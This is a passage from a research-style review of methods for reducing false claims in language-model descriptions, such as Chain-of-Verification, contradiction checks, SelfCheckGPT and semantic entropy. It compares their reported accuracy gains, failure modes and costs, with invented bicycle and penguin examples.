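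The order of the fields can matter. On another task, GPT-3.5 always put the answer before the reasoning in its strictest JSON setting, so the reasoning could not improve the answer. But on classification tasks, this setting often worked as well as or better than ordinary text, perhaps because it limited the possible answers.

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten newer models with mathematics, science and logic questions. Asking for a format without enforcing it lowered the average accuracy of the six open models by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points. Three of the four closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, did not lose accuracy on average. The structured answers were usually shorter, and large changes in length were associated with more wrong answers.

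Researchers disagree about whether asking for a fixed structure or enforcing it lowers accuracy. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the loss to asking. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), asking changed the accuracy of three models by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcement lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by another 25.3 points and that of the other two by much less. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found that enforcement in small models raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of right answers from 19.7% to 11.0%, so nearly nine in ten outputs were correctly formatted but wrong.

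These losses probably overstate the risk for descriptions. Most of the tasks needed several steps of reasoning, while describing a snail mainly requires recall, and the classification results suggest that a fixed format does less harm on tasks like that. For the strongest current models, the loss is probably close to zero.

For a small open model, it may be safer to request a free description and then have the model move its contents into the template. Across the open models, Lee and colleagues found that answering freely and reformatting afterwards significantly improved accuracy over direct formatting in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. The template still needs to allow empty fields, because if it requires a sound and the free description doesn't mention one, the model has to fill the field without evidence, like the models in Usman's test.

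## Does drafting, checking and revising reduce errors?

Asking a model to draft a description, check it and revise it can remove many false claims if the check doesn't repeat the draft's mistakes. In the best-known experiment, on biographies written by a 2023 model, this process removed about half of the unsupported claims and about 5% of the supported ones. Nobody seems to have repeated that experiment on descriptions of everyday objects or animals, and models that already reason before answering probably benefit less from the process.

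### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its own work in four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer as usual.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that test the draft's claims.
3. It answers the questions.
4. It revises the draft to fit the answers.

In one example, the model's draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. To check the draft, the model answers a question about where she was born. It answers Chicago and leaves her out of the final list.

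The researchers compared several versions, which differ mainly in what the model can see when it answers the questions. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft in view. In the two-step version, it answers all the questions in a new prompt that doesn't include the draft. In the factored version, every question gets its own prompt, so the model sees neither the draft nor its other answers. A fourth version, factor+revise, adds a step to the factored version. Before revising, the model compares each claim with the answer to its question and marks the claim consistent, partly consistent or inconsistent.

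Dhuliawala and colleagues tested these versions on Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. The tasks were to write 56 easier lists (such as politicians born in Boston) and 55 harder ones (such as orchids found only in Vietnam), answer 418 questions with several short answers each, and write biographies.

| | Easier lists (precision) | Harder lists (precision) | Short answers (F1) | Biographies (FActScore) |
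|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 0.39 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | – | – |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 0.48 | 63.7 |
| Factor+revise | – | – | – | 71.4 |

Every version beat the draft, and on all four tasks hiding the draft worked better than showing it. With so few lists, the differences between the two-step and factored versions could easily be due to chance.

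The gain in precision came with a loss of coverage. On the easier lists, the two-step version cut the wrong names per list by 77%, from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the right ones by 36%, from 0.59 to 0.38.

The biographies lost much less supported information. Multiplying the average number of facts by the FActScore gives about 9.3 supported and 7.3 unsupported facts per draft, compared with 8.8 and 3.5 after factor+revise. Shorter texts alone probably don't explain the improvement, because cutting another model's biographies to ten sentences raised their FActScore only from 41.3 to 42.7.

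### Why the check should not see the draft

A model is more likely to repeat a false claim from its draft if the draft is in its context during the check. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model's output includes the claim that penguins have fur in 3% of fresh answers, but in 60% of answers when the claim is already in its draft. A check with the draft in context would then miss the error 60% of the time, and a fresh check only 3% of the time. But hiding the draft won't help if the model makes the error in nearly every fresh answer.

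Only about 17% of the names in Llama 65B's easier draft lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual questions about those names correctly. This may be partly because models are worse at naming people born in a given place than at naming a given person's birthplace. Descriptions don't have this problem, so asking separate questions may improve them less.

Open questions also seem to work better than yes-or-no questions. On the harder lists, the factored version reached a precision of 22% with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no ones. This small difference may arise because models sometimes agree with a false fact suggested in a question. For example, ChatGPT correctly gave the birthday of Fumio Kishida, the Japanese politician, as 29 July 1957, but agreed that he was born on 27 July when a question suggested that date.

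### A bicycle in stages

The following example applies factor+revise to a description of a bicycle. The prompts and outputs are invented, and the draft contains nine true claims and one false one.

| Stage | Prompt | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Describe an ordinary bicycle in ten simple claims. | It has two wheels, a frame, a saddle, handlebars and two pedals. The rider turns the pedals with the feet. A chain connects the pedals to the front wheel. The handlebars steer it. Brakes slow it. It has no engine. |
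| Plan | Here is a description of a bicycle: (the draft). Write one question to test each claim, without giving the claim away. | How many wheels does a bicycle have? Which wheel does a bicycle's chain drive? (and eight more) |
| Answer, in a new conversation for each question | Which wheel does a bicycle's chain drive? | The rear wheel. |
| Compare, once for each claim | Claim: a chain connects the pedals to the front wheel. Another source says that the chain drives the rear wheel. Are these consistent? | Inconsistent. |
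| Revise | Here are the draft and the results of the comparisons. Correct or remove the inconsistent claims, and leave the others unchanged. | The same description, except that a chain connects the pedals to the rear wheel. |

The phrase "another source" follows Dhuliawala and colleagues' prompts, which present the model's answers this way. The full procedure takes 23 calls to the model: one draft, one plan, ten answers, ten comparisons and one revision. Skipping the comparisons reduces this to 13 calls, and also answering all ten questions in one prompt reduces it to four.

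A real check will miss some false claims and reject some true ones. Suppose it removes 70% of false claims and 5% of true ones. An average description then keeps 0.30 false claims and 8.55 true ones, so the share of false claims falls from 10% to $0.30/8.85$, or about 3.4%. In general, if $e$ is the share of false claims in the draft, and the check removes a share $d$ of the false claims and a share $w$ of the true ones, the new share is

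$$e' = \frac{e(1-d)}{e(1-d) + (1-e)(1-w)}$$

If the checker makes the same mistakes as the writer, it might remove only 20% of the false claims. That leaves 0.80 false claims and 8.55 true ones, so the share of false claims falls to about 8.6%. The table also shows this calculation for a more accurate writer. In every row, the check removes 5% of true claims.

| False claims in the draft | False claims removed | False claims afterwards | True claims lost for each false one removed |
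|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 3.4% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 20% | 8.6% | 2.3 |
| 1% | 70% | 0.3% | 7 |
| 1% | 20% | 0.8% | 25 |

The strongest current models are probably closer to the rows that start at 1%, where most of what the check removes is true.

### Eliciting contradictions and removing them

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, looked for errors by having a model write each sentence of a description a second time. Four models described 30 subjects from Wikipedia, three times each. The researchers then processed each sentence in four steps:

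1. A program extracts a fact from the sentence and blanks out its last part, as in "He; was born; _".
2. The model that wrote the description sees the sentences before this one and writes a new sentence that fills the gap. It doesn't see the original sentence.
3. A checking model explains whether the two sentences contradict each other, then answers yes or no.
4. If the answer is yes, the checking model rewrites the original sentence without the conflicting information.

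One description said that the computer scientist William Freeman was born in the United States in 1955, but the new sentence gave the year as 1960. The revision kept the country and removed the year. Freeman was born in 1957, so choosing either year would have left an error. Both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions.

The procedure elicited a contradictory alternative for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences, 15.7% of GPT-4's, and 22.9% of those from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. A reader of the descriptions would have found fewer contradictions, because the alternative sentences did not appear in them.

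The researchers ran the procedure three times on each description and deleted any sentence that still failed the check. With ChatGPT as the checker, this removed 89.5% of the contradictions from ChatGPT's descriptions and 76.3% to 85.4% from the other models'. Weaker checkers removed far fewer of the contradictions from ChatGPT's descriptions, 44.4% with Llama 2 70B and 25.5% with Vicuna-13B.

The revised descriptions had between 95.1% and 100.8% as many informative sentences as the originals. But the researchers counted a sentence as informative if it produced no contradiction, which is a poor measure of how much detail the descriptions lost. For example, "Freeman was born in the United States" counts as fully informative even though the revision removed the date.

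The method compares only sentences written for the same place in a text, so in the invented penguin description it would not directly compare "flightless" in the first sentence with "flies" in the last. It also misses any false claim that the model makes in both versions of a sentence.

### Asking many times and comparing

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) compared each text with 20 alternatives instead of one. GPT-3 wrote 238 passages, mostly about people, and then 20 further versions of each at a higher temperature. For every sentence, ChatGPT judged whether each of the 20 versions supported it. The sentence's score is the average

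$$S = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{n=1}^{20} x_n$$

where $x_n$ is 0 if version $n$ supports the sentence, 1 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if the answer is unclear. A high score suggests a hallucination.

Ranking sentences by this score separated inaccurate ones from accurate ones well. The area under the precision–recall curve was 93.4, compared with 73.0 for a random ranking, which is that high because 73% of the sentences were inaccurate. Using four versions instead of 20 lowered the score's correlation with people's ratings of whole passages only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76.

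Manakul and colleagues note that they had not tested texts about objects. In such texts, looking for support could wrongly flag an obvious attribute, such as a turtle's head, because most versions may not mention it. A variant of the score that compares signs of contradiction with signs of agreement did almost as well (92.5) and may suit everyday things better.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, got around the problem of omitted facts by asking about each claim directly. They split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim might answer, and collected three new answers to every question. They then grouped answers with the same meaning and measured disagreement by entropy:

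$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. Suppose a model is asked ten times what covers a penguin's body. If nine answers mean feathers and one means fur, $H$ is 0.33. If the answers split evenly, $H$ is 0.69. If all ten mean the same thing, $H$ is 0, even if they all wrongly mean fur.

On shorter questions, with ten answers to each, this method ranked a wrong answer as less certain than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A method based on the model's own judgement of whether an answer was true did so about 70% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues call errors that vary between attempts "confabulations". Kim and colleagues would call many of these errors "semantic illusions", because some attempts give the right answer.

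All these methods have a serious weakness in catching errors that don't vary. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models each question another 15 times and looked for wrong answers that never changed in meaning. Larger models made fewer varying errors, but not fewer constant ones. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at detecting varying errors, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 at detecting constant ones, where 0.5 is chance.

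A different model may catch errors that the model that wrote the draft can't. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B always got wrong in the same way. Re-checking in the NOVA study also benefited from a second model, with GPT-4o checking other models' answers. But models may share more errors about everyday things if those errors are popular myths that appear throughout their training text.

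Repeated sampling can also be used to write a description instead of checking one. *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (2024) describes a method that splits many answers into sentences, groups similar ones and keeps the largest groups. Hansen and Hebart similarly pooled attributes from 30 runs. Pooling can include true attributes that a single answer would leave out, so it could improve coverage as well as precision.

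### When self-correction makes answers worse

A model that reviews its work without outside information can replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. GPT-4's fell from 82.0% to 79.5%, a difference of only five questions out of 200.

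Huang and colleagues think that asking GPT-3.5 to review its answer pushed it towards the test's other options, which often look plausible. A description has no list of wrong options, so reviewing one is probably less risky.

Huang and colleagues also explain why some earlier studies reported large gains. Some used the answer key to stop the model from changing right answers. With the key, GPT-3.5's score rose to 89.7% on the same test. In another study, the request for a revision contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt of a writing task, the model scored 81.8 without revision and 75.1 with it. A fair test of a staged prompt should therefore give the drafting prompt the same advice as the checking prompt, such as to leave out doubtful claims.

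Whether self-correction helps depends on how often the first answer is right. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, used Chain-of-Verification with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult sets of questions. It corrected 40.8% of the wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of the right ones. If these rates stayed the same at every level of accuracy $a$, the method would help only if

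$$0.408\,(1-a) > 0.075\,a, \quad\text{that is, if } a < 84.5\%$$

A model that started at 99% accuracy would fall to about 92%. The rates would probably be different on easy questions, but the averages across models show a similar pattern. Chain-of-Verification raised accuracy by 18.9 percentage points on a very hard science test, where models started at 18.6%. It lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on CommonsenseQA, where they started at 80.0%, though a drop that small could be due to chance with about 100 questions.

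A description allows a safer kind of revision, because the model can delete a rejected claim without replacing it. If 1% of claims were false and the check had the same rates as Claude's, deleting every rejected claim would reduce the share of false claims to 0.64%, but would also delete 7.5% of the true claims. For an already accurate model, deleting doubtful claims or sending them to a person seems better than letting the model rewrite them.

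### Models that already think before answering

Many current models already draft and check in their reasoning before they answer. In *ELAIPBench* (2025), a test on research papers about AI, self-verification made up about half of the models' reasoning text, and some of it was repetitive and ineffective. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that the text after a model's first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%. Models also did more of this checking on easier problems.

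Thinking helps models recall stored facts, but it doesn't reliably prevent false claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* compares two reasoning models from 2025 with similar models that don't reason. Both reasoning models made more false claims in long answers. One of them, QwQ-32B, had a precision of 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for its counterpart. Models can also replace a right answer with a wrong one when they think. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026), thinking changed 12.3% of a very small model's answers to trivia questions from wrong to right and 5.4% from right to wrong. That 5.4% was more than a fifth of the answers the model had got right without thinking, although some would probably have changed on any second attempt. Longer thinking reduced hallucinations in some models and increased them in others,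 according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025).

Adding explicit stages to reasoning models has had mixed results. Tie and colleagues found only marginal gains, though they counted DeepSeek-V3 as a reasoning model, which many would not. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models up to five turns to improve their answers to 1,000 hard problems in fields such as law and mathematics. Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 percentage points, reaching 31.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points. When the researchers told models which requirements their answers had failed to meet, most of the large models scored above 90%. These models could fix errors that were pointed out to them but rarely found the errors themselves.

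Results are more encouraging in mathematics. *BiVerify* (2026) describes a verification method that raised DeepSeek-Pro's scores on two sets of competition problems by 53.3 and 40.0 points. The gains were smaller when a DeepSeek model was already in thinking mode, because it started with a higher score. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) reports that even thinking models improved when the prompt included a possible answer, right or wrong, and asked them to verify it first. However, a model can often check a mathematical answer by working backwards from it, whereas checking from memory whether penguins have feathers relies on the same memory that produced the draft.

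Asking a reasoning model separately whether a thing exists, before requesting a description, might still prevent some invented descriptions. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on things that don't exist, found that reasoning models did better than other models when asked whether a thing existed, but hallucinated more on other kinds of request.

Developers can also train a model to carry out these stages. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), a report on a set of Arabic language models, describes training a model to draft an answer, ask and answer a check question, revise, judge whether its answers agree, and then respond or decline. The training skips false draft answers so the model learns from the checks without learning to repeat the mistakes. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) reports that this kind of training removed errors while keeping more correct answers than a method based on agreement between samples.

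Separate drafting, checking and revising stages will probably add little when the strongest thinking models describe familiar things. Their reasoning resembles the joint version of Chain-of-Verification, because the model makes each check with its earlier guesses still in context. A separate stage seems most worth keeping when it uses a fresh context or a different model. Nobody appears to have tested this on everyday descriptions.

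### What the checks cost

The cost depends on how many claims or sentences need checking and how many times the model answers.

| Method | Cost without the check | Cost with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Factor+revise, for the ten-claim bicycle | 1 call | 23 calls |
| SelfCheckGPT, for eight sentences and 20 versions | 1 call | 181 calls |
| Removing contradictions from a ChatGPT description | 259 tokens | About 23,000 tokens |
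| Chain-of-Verification in one call, for a mathematics problem | 791 tokens | 2,019 tokens |

SelfCheckGPT's 181 calls consist of one draft, 20 further versions and 160 judgements. Using four further versions instead would reduce the total to 37. Mündler and colleagues estimate that removing contradictions costs about five cents per description at 2023 prices. Many of the calls in these methods are short and can run at the same time, so the delay can grow more slowly than the cost.

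Extra calls to a model can improve answers even without self-criticism. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) therefore compared several methods with repeated sampling, which means asking the question several times and keeping the most common answer. The comparisons matched the number of tokens used, and covered mathematics problems and models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Repeated sampling did better in all 18 comparisons with methods in which a model inspected its own output, though only ten of the differences were statistically reliable. For the largest model, three rounds of criticism and rewriting still did significantly worse than repeated sampling.

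Mirzaei also had models choose the best of eight answers and compared this with counting the answers and taking the most common one. Counting was better by 8.0 and 11.3 points on the two tests for the smallest model, but by only 2.0 and 1.3 points for the largest, and these smaller differences could be due to chance. Choosing may therefore become as good as counting in stronger models. Counting is also harder to use for descriptions, because they have to be split into claims first.

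A check can also fail without anyone noticing. One method in Mirzaei's study retried a problem only if the model rated its own answer wrong. The smallest model rated every answer correct, so it never retried. Anyone using a staged prompt can test for this by planting false claims in some drafts, such as a bicycle with three pedals, and counting how many the check catches. Planted errors may be easier to catch than the model's own, so the share caught is best read as an upper limit.
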